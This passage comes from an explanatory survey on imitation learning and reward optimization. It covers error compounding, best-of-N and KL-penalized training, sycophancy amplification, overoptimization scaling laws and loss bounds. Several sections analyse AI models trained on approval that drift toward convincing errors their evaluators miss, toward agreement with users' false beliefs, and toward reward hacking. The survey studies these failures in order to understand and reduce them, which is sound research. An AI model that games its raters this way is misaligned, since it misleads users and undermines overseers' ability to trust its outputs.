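which is about 187 for 100 steps and a corruption rate of 5 percent. At that rate, only 0.6 percent of complete demonstrations contain no slip. The paper proves that every method restricted to recorded demonstrations faces this kind of exponential growth in the worst case, and it recommends training on expert feedback about the learner's own attempts instead.

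### Where compounding remains

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can get the shortfall below roughly

$$\frac{|S| \, H^2}{n}$$

where |S| is the number of possible situations. This holds even if the demonstrator is deterministic and answers queries. It doesn't contradict the linear bound, because the correct action in a given situation may be different at every step, so nothing the imitator learns at one step applies to another. Nor does it contradict the bound for DAgger, because the worst case includes mistakes that nobody can undo. An imitator that finds itself in a situation it has no data about simply has to guess. It can do better if it knows exactly how each action changes the situation, for instance from an accurate simulator. The bound then improves by a factor of at least the square root of H, or 10 for a task of 100 steps.

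The earlier bounds are useless for robots because they depend on an error rate that counts mismatches with the demonstrator. A language model can choose exactly the token that a writer chose, but a robot arm that should turn 30 degrees will turn 29.8 or 30.1, so its error rate is close to 100 percent. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that such small errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps. A deviation that grows by 10 percent a step is nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

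This can happen even in stable systems, where deviations die out if nobody interferes. Simchowitz and colleagues prove it using two possible machines, each with an expert whose corrections keep it steady. The demonstrations don't reveal which machine the imitator is controlling, and corrections that suit one make the other swing out of control. Doing nothing would be safe with either machine, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. In a simulation based on the proof, doing nothing eventually produced smaller errors than any of the trained imitators.

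The proof covers imitators that respond smoothly to the current situation, with at most a fixed amount of randomness. Many robotics developers instead use *action chunking*, in which the robot commits to several actions at a time. Chunking reduced the errors in the same simulation. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) studies a setting in which errors can double with each step. Over 20 steps, they can grow by a factor of about a million, which chunks of five actions reduce to about 1,300. In the paper's theory, a policy that chose each action from an earlier situation, without chunks, did equally well. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also prevent exponential growth. But Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system itself is unstable, no method can prevent exponential growth using recordings alone.

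Developers can also round continuous actions to a finite list. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), the rounding error adds to the error from limited data, and in general both errors grow in proportion to H. More demonstrations don't remove the rounding error.

### Imitators that can't match their demonstrators

The reassuring results of Foster and colleagues also assume that one of the candidate policies matches the demonstrator exactly. This assumption can fail if the demonstrator notices things the imitator cannot observe, or behaves in ways too complicated for the model to represent. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls the resulting error *misspecification error* and notes that neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove it.

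Misspecification error can also compound. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) constructs cases in which the best candidate is close to the demonstrator, but next-token training picks a worse one. Closeness is measured by the squared *Hellinger distance*, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If the best candidate's squared distance is 0.001, training on 100-step runs may choose one at roughly 0.1. The data contains enough information to avoid this, but the known method requires too much computation to be practical. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that every training objective that adds up losses step by step has this problem.

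*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) also suggests that misspecification (the imitator being unable to represent the expert exactly) may matter more than a shortage of data. In its experiments, the shortfall of plain imitation rose strongly with the number of steps, while DAgger's rose less. Foster and colleagues had found little such growth in similar tasks, where the imitator could represent the expert exactly.

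These results are consistent with one another, given their assumptions. The table shows how many demonstrations a developer needs, in the worst case, to keep the shortfall at the same number of points when a task doubles in length and each step is still worth up to 1 point.

| Assumptions | Demonstrations needed for a task twice as long | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic demonstrator, parameters shared across steps | Twice as many | Foster and colleagues |
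| Varying demonstrator, parameters shared across steps | Four times as many | Foster and colleagues |
| Deterministic demonstrator, separate rule for each step | Four times as many | Rajaraman and colleagues |
| Continuous actions, smooth and simple imitator | A number that grows exponentially with length | Simchowitz and colleagues |
| Imitator that can't represent the demonstrator | Possibly no number is enough | Rohatgi and colleagues |

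People vary, and no model represents a person exactly, so a developer who trains an AI to imitate people can't rely on the most favorable result in the table.

### What a guarantee is worth to an overseer

These bounds compare the imitator with whatever the demonstrator does, so they hold even if the demonstrator performs badly. They also hold for every way of scoring a run within the allowed range, which is useful to an overseer who can't write down everything she cares about. If she never deletes other people's files, a close enough imitator will rarely delete them either, even though nobody told it that this matters.

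The same reasoning applies to the demonstrator's flaws. If a run scores 1 when it contains a particular error and 0 when it doesn't, a close imitator must get nearly the same average score as the demonstrator. Suppose a programmer makes an error in 2 percent of her functions, and the probability of any event differs by at most half a percentage point between her and the imitator. The imitator then makes that error in 1.5 to 2.5 percent of functions. The guarantee therefore rules out an imitator that makes the error much less often than she does, as well as one that makes it much more often.

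The half a percentage point in this example is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the imitator and the demonstrator give to any event. By definition, for any event B:

$$P_{\text{imitator}}(B) \le P_{\text{demonstrator}}(B) + \text{distance}$$

If the distance is 1 percent, an ordinary mistake that the demonstrator makes in 10 percent of runs can occur in at most 11 percent of the imitator's runs. But a disaster that she would cause once in a billion runs could occur in 1 percent of the imitator's, which is ten million times as often. Both changes add about 1 percentage point, so the bound counts them equally.

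A sharper inequality from Foster and colleagues limits the imitator's probability of a disaster to twice the demonstrator's plus the squared Hellinger distance. If that squared distance is 0.0001, the limit for the one-in-a-billion disaster is about 0.01 percent, which is still 100,000 times the demonstrator's probability. In the earlier example with a million candidate policies, their theory would require about 34 billion complete demonstrations to bring the squared distance down to one in a billion, which is more than an overseer could collect.

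### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator with rare disasters in mind. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. With the remaining probability, the demonstrator chooses instead. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 30 and 70 percent, and another gives both 50 percent, the imitator takes the first action 30 percent of the time and the second 50 percent, and the demonstrator chooses the other 20 percent of the time. The imitator therefore takes an action on its own only if every plausible model gives that action a nonzero probability.

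Cohen and colleagues tried this in a small simulation of a travel agency whose three clients would quit if the restaurant recommendations no longer suited them. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit.

They also prove that, if the correct model of the demonstrator stays in the set, the upper limit on an event's probability under the imitator approaches zero as the event becomes less likely under the demonstrator. But the limit falls extremely slowly. Even with only two equally plausible models, two possible actions, 100 steps and the imitator's caution setting, α, at 0.1, the limit is below 100 percent only for events that the demonstrator would cause less than once in 10<sup>460</sup> runs. At this setting, the correct model also has up to a 20 percent chance of dropping out of the set. A smaller α reduces that chance but makes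 the limit even looser.

The theorem thus shows that an imitator can in principle keep rare events rare, but it gives a developer no usable number. It also requires one of the models to describe the demonstrator exactly, which Cohen and colleagues consider infeasible in many settings.

### Does an imitator never do anything its demonstrator wouldn't?

Christiano's copycat was appealing because it would never do anything its user wouldn't do. Cohen and Hutter rely on a similar idea in their 2025 defense of imitation in *AI Magazine*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did, so a model that took control and let people die out would be an extremely poor imitation of anyone. In their view, an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, so claims that it won't need unusually rigorous support.

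In *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes a robot that learns to stack blocks by imitating a human but can't copy the human well. The human stacks the blocks in about 3 seconds 95 percent of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5 percent. The robot can't move that fast. It can either stack the blocks in 10 seconds or fail in much the same way as the human does. The overseer would want it to stack them slowly every time. But the human never stacks them slowly, so failure is the only behavior the two have in common, and by many measures the robot copies the human most closely by always failing.

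KL divergence is one of those measures, but the result depends on its direction. For two distributions P and Q, the divergence from P to Q is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

and it is infinite if P ever does something that Q never does. From robot to human, it is infinite if the robot ever stacks the blocks slowly. It is finite only if the robot always fails, when it equals the logarithm of 1/0.05, or about 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). From human to robot, it is infinite for every option, because the robot can never match the human's fast successes.

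Ordinary imitation training minimizes the divergence from human to robot, as Xu, Li and Yu set out in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020). In Christiano's example, this objective therefore gives no reason to prefer slow success to failure. The robot's behavior depends on how its training approximates a goal that it can't reach.

Ordinary training also penalizes inhuman behavior only lightly. Suppose a model acts exactly like the human 99 percent of the time and does something no human would do the other 1 percent. The divergence from human to model is 0.01 nats, while the divergence from model to human is infinite. To ensure that a model never did anything its demonstrator wouldn't do, a developer would have to limit the divergence from model to human, but in the robot's case that limit would rule out slow stacking.

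Total variation distance is a little more favorable. A robot that stacks slowly 95 percent of the time and fails 5 percent is as far from the human as one that always fails, at a distance of 0.95. But at that distance the guarantee doesn't rule out any failure rate, because adding 0.95 to the human's failure rate of 0.05 gives an upper limit of 100 percent for the robot's.

Christiano concluded that a real imitator can't be guaranteed to do only what its user would do, and that such a guarantee would be undesirable because the robot's best action is one the human never takes. He thought the most sensible response was to fall back on maximization, for example by having a person rate how well each action reproduces the intended behavior and training the robot to get the highest rating. A robot trained that way would learn to stack the blocks slowly, because any rater can see that this is better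 than letting the pile collapse.

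## How does optimizing for approval amplify an evaluator's errors?

Anyone watching the robot can see whether the blocks have fallen, but a wrong answer to a question may look right. Suppose 80 percent of a base policy's answers are correct, 15 percent are visibly wrong, and 5 percent are wrong but convincing. The evaluator scores correct answers 1 and visibly wrong ones 0, but she scores convincing errors 1.2 because they sound more confident than correct answers do.

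The developer applies best-of-N sampling to these scores. The sampling returns a convincing error if at least one of the N candidates is one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95<sup>N</sup>. It returns a visible error only if all N candidates are visibly wrong, which happens with probability 0.15<sup>N</sup>. Actual quality is the share of answers that are correct, and perceived quality is the share that the evaluator takes to be correct.

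| N | Actual quality | Visible errors | Convincing errors | Perceived quality | Share of errors the evaluator can't see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 15% | 5% | 85% | 25% |
| 2 | 88% | 2.25% | 9.75% | 97.8% | 81% |
| 4 | 81.4% | 0.05% | 18.5% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 16 | 44% | almost none | 56% | about 100% | about 100% |

Optimizing for approval first reduces errors and then increases them. With two candidates, the error rate falls from 20 to 12 percent, but convincing errors almost double. With four candidates, the error rate is nearly back to 20 percent, and the evaluator, who at first caught three out of four errors, now misses almost all of them. From five candidates on, users would get better answers from the base policy. The evaluator never sees the error rate rise, because the quality she perceives keeps going up.

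Most of this harm comes from the evaluator's preference for convincing errors. If she merely failed to notice them and scored them 1, the same as correct answers, best-of-N would choose between the two at random, and convincing errors would never make up more than 5/85, or 5.9 percent, of the answers it returned. If she had slight doubts and scored them 0.8, best-of-N would return one only when no candidate was correct, or about 0.1 percent of the time with four candidates. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so scoring convincing errors 1.01 does as much harm as scoring them 1.2.

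### Which behaviors grow

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general rule for training with a KL penalty. It applies to any behavior that an answer can show, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. For a single question, the rule is

$$P_t(\text{behavior}) - P_{\text{base}}(\text{behavior}) = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g(y),\, e^{t\,r(y)}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{t\,r(y)}\big]}$$

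Here g(y) is 1 if answer y shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't, and r(y) is the reward model's score for that answer. The optimization pressure t is 1/β, where β is the weight of the KL penalty. The left side is the change in the behavior's probability from the base policy to the optimal policy at pressure t. The subscript on the covariance means that it is taken over answers sampled from the base policy. The covariance is positive if answers that show the behavior tend to have larger values of e<sup>t r(y)</sup> than answers that don't. The denominator is the average of e<sup>t r(y)</sup> over the same answers.

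The rule holds because the optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by e<sup>t r(y)</sup> and then rescales. A behavior becomes more common exactly when the answers that show it have a higher average multiplier than answers overall.

In the opening example with t at 1, the multipliers are 3.32 for a convincing error, 2.72 for a correct answer and 1 for a visible error, and they average 2.49 over the base policy's answers. The share of convincing errors therefore grows from 5 percent to 5 × 3.32/2.49, or 6.7 percent. It reaches 14.5 percent when t is 5 and 32 percent when t is 10. Actual quality peaks at about 89 percent when t is near 2.3 and then falls, so a KL penalty produces the same rise and decline as best-of-N.

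When the pressure is weak, the change is approximately

$$t \times \text{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g(y),\, r(y)\big)$$

In that case, a behavior becomes more common if answers that show it score higher on average than the rest. Convincing errors score 1.2 and the other answers average 0.84, so even slight pressure makes convincing errors more common. With t at 0.1, the approximation gives an increase from 5 to 5.17 percent, which matches the exact rule.

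Under strong pressure, a few extreme scores can matter more than the averages. Suppose a base policy agrees with a user's false belief half the time and corrects it the other half. Every agreeing answer scores 1. Corrections score 0, except for one in a hundred that is brilliant and scores 10. Agreeing answers have the higher average, so weak pressure (t = 0.1) raises agreement to 52 percent. At t = 1, brilliant corrections make up most of the answers, and agreement falls to about 1 percent. The reverse can happen when a rare kind of agreeing answer gets an exceptionally high score. A developer who tests a model under weak pressure may therefore draw the wrong conclusion about stronger pressure.

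If the base policy never shows a behavior, the covariance is zero and the behavior can't grow. More generally, the change in a behavior's probability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its probability under the base policy. A base policy that gives the right answer regardless of what the user believes has hardly any sycophancy to amplify. In this sense, optimizing for approval selects among errors that the base policy already makes. If that policy is an imitator, many of those errors come from its demonstrators.

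The protection is weaker for behaviors that are very rare but still possible. A language model gives almost any text a probability above zero, and the multiplier grows exponentially. If a convincing error has a probability of one in a million and a score of 2, compared with 1 for a correct answer, the optimal policy at a pressure of 20 gives that error more than 99 percent of the time. A real training run might never sample an error that rare, in which case the model couldn't learn to favor it.

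For best-of-N, Shapira and colleagues prove a similar rule that uses each answer's rank among the base policy's answers instead of the size of its score. The rule assumes that no two candidates tie for the top score.

### How the bias gets into the reward model

The rule takes the scores as given. With sycophancy, the bias in the scores comes from the people who compared answers. Some of their comparisons are between two answers that both agree with the user or both correct him, so they don't show which kind evaluators prefer. Only *mixed pairs*, with one answer of each kind, can give agreeing answers a higher average score than corrections.

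With unlimited data, and if the Bradley-Terry formula describes the evaluators correctly, the difference between two answers' scores equals the log-odds that evaluators prefer one to the other. Averaging the log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer over all mixed pairs gives the average lead of agreeing answers over corrections. If evaluators pick the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time in every mixed pair, the lead is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

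Suppose the base policy agrees with the user half the time. With t at 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5, so the model agrees 60 percent of the time, as often as evaluators prefer it. With t at 5, training multiplies the odds by 1.5 five times, so the model agrees 88 percent of the time. The evaluators' bias is the same in both cases, but the stronger pressure exaggerates it in the model's behavior.

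The lead is an average of log-odds, so its sign can be the opposite of what most verdicts favor. Suppose 95 percent of agreeing answers win 60 percent of their comparisons with corrections, and the other 5 percent are so fawning that they lose 9,999 times out of 10,000. Agreeing answers then win 57 percent of mixed pairs, but their average score is slightly lower than that of corrections. Counting how often evaluators prefer agreement is therefore not quite enough to predict the effect of weak pressure.

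Real preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Shapira and colleagues show that the conclusion still holds if the evaluators' bias is large compared with the errors in the fit. When all the probabilities in mixed pairs lie between 10 and 90 percent, an average misfit of 1 percentage point can reduce the guaranteed lead by 0.11. The lead of 0.41 is large enough to withstand that reduction, but a misfit of 4 points would remove the guarantee.

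Evaluators might prefer agreement because it seems kind, even when they don't share the user's belief, or because they do share it and think the agreeing answer is correct. In both cases, they favor whatever the user believes, so collecting prompts from both sides of a debate doesn't cancel out the bias. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person is especially likely to hold the belief in it.

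### Testing the prediction on sycophancy

To find out how often answers that agree with the user score higher, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken guess ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or a challenge to a correct answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models then scored all the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, though the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

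The researchers then split the prompts by whether agreement or correction had scored higher, and applied best-of-N to a different model. As N grew, the model became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others. The same model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

So on most prompts, optimizing for approval made the model more truthful. A developer who looked only at the average could miss the minority of prompts on which it became less truthful. The 30 to 40 percent figure is uncertain because the two sets of answers probably differed in more than whether they agreed with the user. Answers written to support the user may also sound warmer or more confident, and the study did not control for length or tone. The best-of-N result is better evidence for the rule because it tests the predicted direction on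 another model's answers, though a preference for warmth could produce the same pattern there.

### Penalizing agreement

If agreement grows because its scores are too high, the developer can subtract something from them. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that keeps training from making the model more sycophantic than its base policy. On prompts in which the user holds a false belief, agreeing answers lose λ points:

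$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{t} \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

Here m<sub>1</sub> is the average of e<sup>t r(y)</sup> over the base policy's agreeing answers, and m<sub>0</sub> is the same average over its corrections. If corrections have the higher average, the penalty is zero. The penalized policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one that training without a penalty would produce, among all policies that agree no more often than the base policy does. It therefore keeps as much as possible of whatever else the model learned from the ratings.

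The same formula works for any behavior that the developer can identify. In the opening example with t = 5, it sets a penalty of 0.23 points for each convincing error. These errors then stay at 5 percent instead of rising to 14.5 percent, and actual quality is 94.9 percent instead of 85.4 percent. The penalty keeps the errors from becoming more common but doesn't remove those the base policy already made.

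The great weakness of the penalty for sycophancy is that it requires a way to detect agreement and to tell which prompts contain false beliefs. Agreement is often implicit, for instance when an answer leaves out facts the user wouldn't like, and training against an imperfect detector rewards the forms of agreement that the detector misses. The problem is worse for an evaluator's blind spots, because the evaluator can't help build a detector for errors they don't notice. Papadatos and Freedman reported in 2024 that subtracting an agreement signal from the score made best-of-N less sycophantic, which suggests that detectors can be good enough to help. Nobody has yet shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one, and Shapira and colleagues leave that to future work.

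### Length and style

Evaluators' preferences about style can spread in the same way. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. It warns that visitors may favor answers that are longer, more confident, more conversational or full of emojis, even when the information is about equally good, and that some may vote without reading both answers carefully. It also notes that these biases are hard to separate from genuine preferences. A numbered list can be easier to use, for example, but liking lists becomes an error when it leads evaluators to choose a worse answer.

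Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to isolate five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to have much more of one feature while changing as little else as possible. Then they compared the choices of reward models and chatbot judges with the majority vote of three people. The automated raters chose the list version 89.5 percent of the time and the wordier version 60.1 percent of the time. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases.

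Some of this bias was already in the human ratings used for training. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers had list formatting, people chose it 65.5 percent of the time. The list may often have been the better answer, so this figure isn't a pure measure of taste. If it were, a reward model that learned it perfectly would score lists higher by ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64, and would rank the list first every time the two answers were otherwise equal. Best-of-N would then always choose a list, even though evaluators had preferred the other answer about a third of the time. Sampling an imitator at low temperature exaggerates a majority preference in the same way.

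For other features, the reward models went beyond the human preferences they had learned from. On the rewritten pairs, people slightly disliked the features (an average correlation of −0.12 between the amount of the feature and their choices), while a strong reward model clearly favored them (+0.36). Reward models disagreed with people most about jargon and vagueness, more than 50 percent of the time. Different people had rated the training data, so a difference in taste may explain part of this.

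Bharadwaj and colleagues then added training examples that marked the altered answers as worse. The difference between how often models and people favored the altered answers fell from 20.5 to 10 percentage points, but disagreement with the human majority fell only from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. As with the penalty for agreement, the developer has to know about a bias to correct it this way.

The problem also occurs in direct alignment, where developers train a language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that answers still improved and then got worse as the model moved away from its starting point. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

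### Overoptimization curves

*Overoptimization* means pushing a learned score so far that actual quality falls. Measuring it requires very many trustworthy ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense of human ratings by using a large reward model as the evaluator and treating its score as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, then optimized answers against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

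The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, these formulas fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

R is the gain in gold score, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and the optimization method. The constant a describes how fast quality improves at the start, and b describes how strongly the improvement later reverses. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks.

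Gao and colleagues settled on the formula for best-of-N after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Because best-of-N has a KL divergence of ln N − (N − 1)/N, this was an extrapolation from only about 6 to about 10 nats.

Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher peaks and less decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly did better than chance. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had about the same effect as stopping training earlier. It did not produce better answers at any given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warned that this could depend on their settings.

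More recent work has examined how much pressure a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive the limit

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is the smaller of the two terms, more pressure can still help. When it is the larger, the data is the limit, and additional pressure mainly exploits the reward model's mistakes. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the useful value of K by only about 0.7 nats.

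Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain depends on the amount of data, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each number of comparisons, M, they recorded the highest gold score reached with any number of candidates. This peak grew roughly in proportion to the square root of ln M, as predicted, although a plain logarithm fit almost equally well for the smallest reward model. Adding comparisons therefore improves quality slowly. By the formula, 500 times as many comparisons raise the peak by about 40 percent.

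Quality doesn't have to decline in every case. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a result that quality inevitably rises and then falls under a broad class of methods like best-of-N. But in the opening example, quality would rise indefinitely if the evaluator gave convincing errors a score of 0.8. Whether and when quality falls depends on which answers get the very highest scores.

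### Evaluator error and reward-model error

Both experiments with gold models leave out the evaluator's mistakes. The gold model is right by definition, so every drop in its score comes from the smaller model's failure to predict it. But in the opening example, the scores are exactly the evaluator's own, and quality still collapses. Gao and colleagues describe the mismatch between labels and what people want as a separate source of overoptimization, and call its absence the main limitation of their study.

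A developer can measure the reward model's error separately from the evaluators' error by having the original evaluators rate a sample of the optimized model's answers. The difference between the reward model's predicted ratings and the evaluators' actual ratings is the reward model's error. The difference between the evaluators' ratings and a trusted standard, such as a full test suite, is the evaluators' error. In the opening example, a developer who makes only the first comparison will find nothing wrong.

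The reward model's error often comes from extrapolation. Suppose that longer answers are usually better in the comparisons because most of the short ones leave something out. The reward model may learn that longer is always better. Optimization then produces answers longer than any the evaluators saw, at lengths where that rule is false. Gao and colleagues reported that some of their optimized models wrote very long answers when people would have preferred a short one. The evaluators had made no mistake, and they would have rated the overlong answers lower if they had seen them.

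A good remedy for overoptimization is to stop training from time to time, collect ratings of the model's current answers and train a new reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a training run into k such rounds raises the final gold score by b × d × ln k. Developers can also train several reward models and distrust scores that differ between them. Aouad and colleagues list this among the methods that reduce overoptimization.

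Neither remedy corrects an error that evaluators find convincing. They will keep approving it in every new round, and reward models trained on their ratings will all learn to score it highly, so disagreement among the models won't reveal it. Predicting the evaluators more accurately can even make matters worse, because an accurate reward model will learn their preference for a certain kind of confident mistake, which a crude one might not capture.

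### When random rating errors matter

Random errors do far less harm than biases because they shrink the differences between scores without changing their order. If evaluators prefer answer A to answer B 80 percent of the time and a quarter of all verdicts then flip at random, A still wins 65 percent of comparisons, and its lead in log-odds falls from 1.39 to 0.62. If the scores are learned perfectly, best-of-N still makes the same choices. With a KL penalty, the smaller lead acts like weaker optimization pressure, which the developer can offset by reducing β.

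In one experiment, Aouad and colleagues drew the labels at random using the Bradley-Terry formula, so 33.6 percent of them contradicted the gold model. The peak gold score still grew with the amount of data nearly as predicted, though the fit was slightly worse.

The averaging needs enough data, and it needs more when the answers are similar in quality. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped labels in a set of human comparisons and trained reward models on the result. Flipping 10 percent at random lowered a small model's accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. Flipping 30 percent nearly destroyed the signal when the flipped labels were on the closest pairs, but left it mostly intact when they were on the clearest ones. Evaluators are also likely to make the most mistakes on close pairs.

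Flipping half of the labels removed all information about quality from them. The scores of a reward model trained on these labels had a correlation of 0.39 with answer length, compared with 0.16 for a model trained on clean labels. When Wu used this model to choose among up to 64 answers, the scores of the chosen answers rose steadily with the number of candidates, but the choices were no better than random. A rising score is therefore not evidence that the ratings contained useful information.

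Even with good data, some random error remains in every score, and picking the highest score favors answers whose errors happen to be positive. Gao and colleagues give a formula for the case in which a score is the sum of actual quality and independent noise, both normally distributed. On average, the share of an answer's lead in score that reflects actual quality is

$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

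If the two variances are equal, half of the lead is luck on average. If quality and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 16 candidates has an average score of 2.5 and an average quality of 1.25. Without noise, its average quality would be 1.77. The developer still gains from choosing it, since under these assumptions a higher score always means higher expected quality. The declines in the gold score must therefore have had some other cause.

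One possible cause is noise that affects some answers more than others. Suppose half of a base policy's answers are routine, with a quality of 1 that evaluators rate exactly. The other half are strange answers with a quality of 0. Evaluators find these hard to judge, so their ratings are right on average but vary with a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-4 selects a strange answer 31 percent of the time, down from 50 percent for a single draw, because most strange answers get ratings below 1. But with best-of-16 the figure rises to 73 percent, because the 16 candidates usually include at least one strange answer rated above 1 by chance.

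No evaluator in this example is biased toward strange answers, but strong optimization pressure favors those answers as if every evaluator were. This is easy to fix here, because averaging 25 independent ratings of each answer would reduce the standard deviation to 0.2, and a strange answer would almost never score highest. Averaging would not help with the convincing errors in the opening example, because they score 1.2 every time.

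## What limits can be put on the loss from optimizing for approval?

The *loss* from optimizing for approval is the difference in average actual quality between the best possible policy and the one the developer ends up with. Any limit on this loss depends on assumptions about the ratings or the training. If evaluators might give their highest score to the worst possible output, and training might find that output, no useful limit exists. Strong assumptions give tight limits but are hard to justify.

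### If every rating is nearly right

Suppose that ratings and actual quality use the same scale, and that no rating of any possible output is off by more than ε. Let Q(π) be the average actual quality of a policy's outputs and A(π) their average rating. If π* is the best policy, and π̂ is an approval optimizer with the highest average rating of all policies, then

$$Q(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; A(\hat\pi) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; A(\pi^*) - \varepsilon$$
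$$A(\pi^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; Q(\pi^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

so the loss is at most 2ε. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings that are never off by more than 0.05 limit the loss to 0.1. The loss can really be that large. If evaluators give 0.55 both to an answer worth 0.5 and to one worth 0.6, the optimizer may choose the worse one.

The assumption rarely holds, because it covers outputs that nobody has seen. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>470</sup> possible texts of 100 tokens, and a single badly overrated text sets ε for all of them. In the earlier example, 5 percent of the base policy's answers were convincing errors, which were worth 0 but scored 1.2. With ε at 1.2, the bound allows a loss of 2.4, although no policy can lose more than 1.

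The same argument gives a more useful result if the errors are averaged:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \text{average overrating of } \hat\pi\text{'s outputs} \;+\; \text{average underrating of } \pi^*\text{'s outputs}$$

Mistakes about outputs that neither policy produces don't matter, so a developer may not need every rating to be accurate.

### If the ratings are right on average

A developer can't check every possible output but can check a sample from the base policy against a trusted standard. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the inaccuracy of the ratings by their mean squared error on such outputs:

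$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{base}}\big[(r(y) - q(y))^2\big]$$

Here r(y) is the rating of output y, q(y) is its actual quality, and ε is now a typical error instead of the largest one.

A small typical error doesn't guarantee a small loss. Suppose evaluators rate every output correctly, except for one in 10,000 that is worth 0 and gets the top score of 1. The mean squared error is 0.0001, so ε is only 0.01. But under enough optimization pressure, the model will produce only these worthless outputs.

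How much an average error can hurt depends on how far training moves the model from the outputs on which the developer measured it. The *coverage coefficient* of a policy π expresses this distance:

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}\right]$$

The coefficient is the average factor by which the new policy's outputs are more likely than they were under the base policy. The base policy has a coefficient of 1. A policy that returns only outputs from a class that made up 5 percent of the base policy's outputs, in their original proportions, has a coefficient of 20. The lower the coefficient, the better the base policy *covers* the new policy.

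By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average rating error on a policy's outputs is at most ε times the square root of its coverage coefficient. In the example with one bad output in 10,000, the coefficient is 10,000 and the limit is 0.01 × 100, or 1, which is exactly what happens. Applying the inequality to both the overrating and the underrating gives

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \varepsilon\left(\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)} + \sqrt{C(\pi^*)}\right)$$

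If both coefficients are close to 1, this is again about 2ε.

No method of choosing outputs using the same ratings can avoid this problem entirely. Huang and colleagues prove that, for every method, there are cases in which the loss is at least ε√C/4, where ε is the typical rating error and C is an upper limit on the coverage coefficient of the better policy. If ε is 0.01 and C is 400, the loss in such cases is at least 0.05, five times the typical rating error.

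### How much more common can an error become?

Best-of-N sampling limits coverage loss automatically. It can return an error of a certain kind only if at least one of its N candidates contains that error. The chance of this is at most N times the chance for a single candidate, so

$$P_{\text{best-of-}N}(\text{error}) \;\le\; N \times P_{\text{base}}(\text{error})$$

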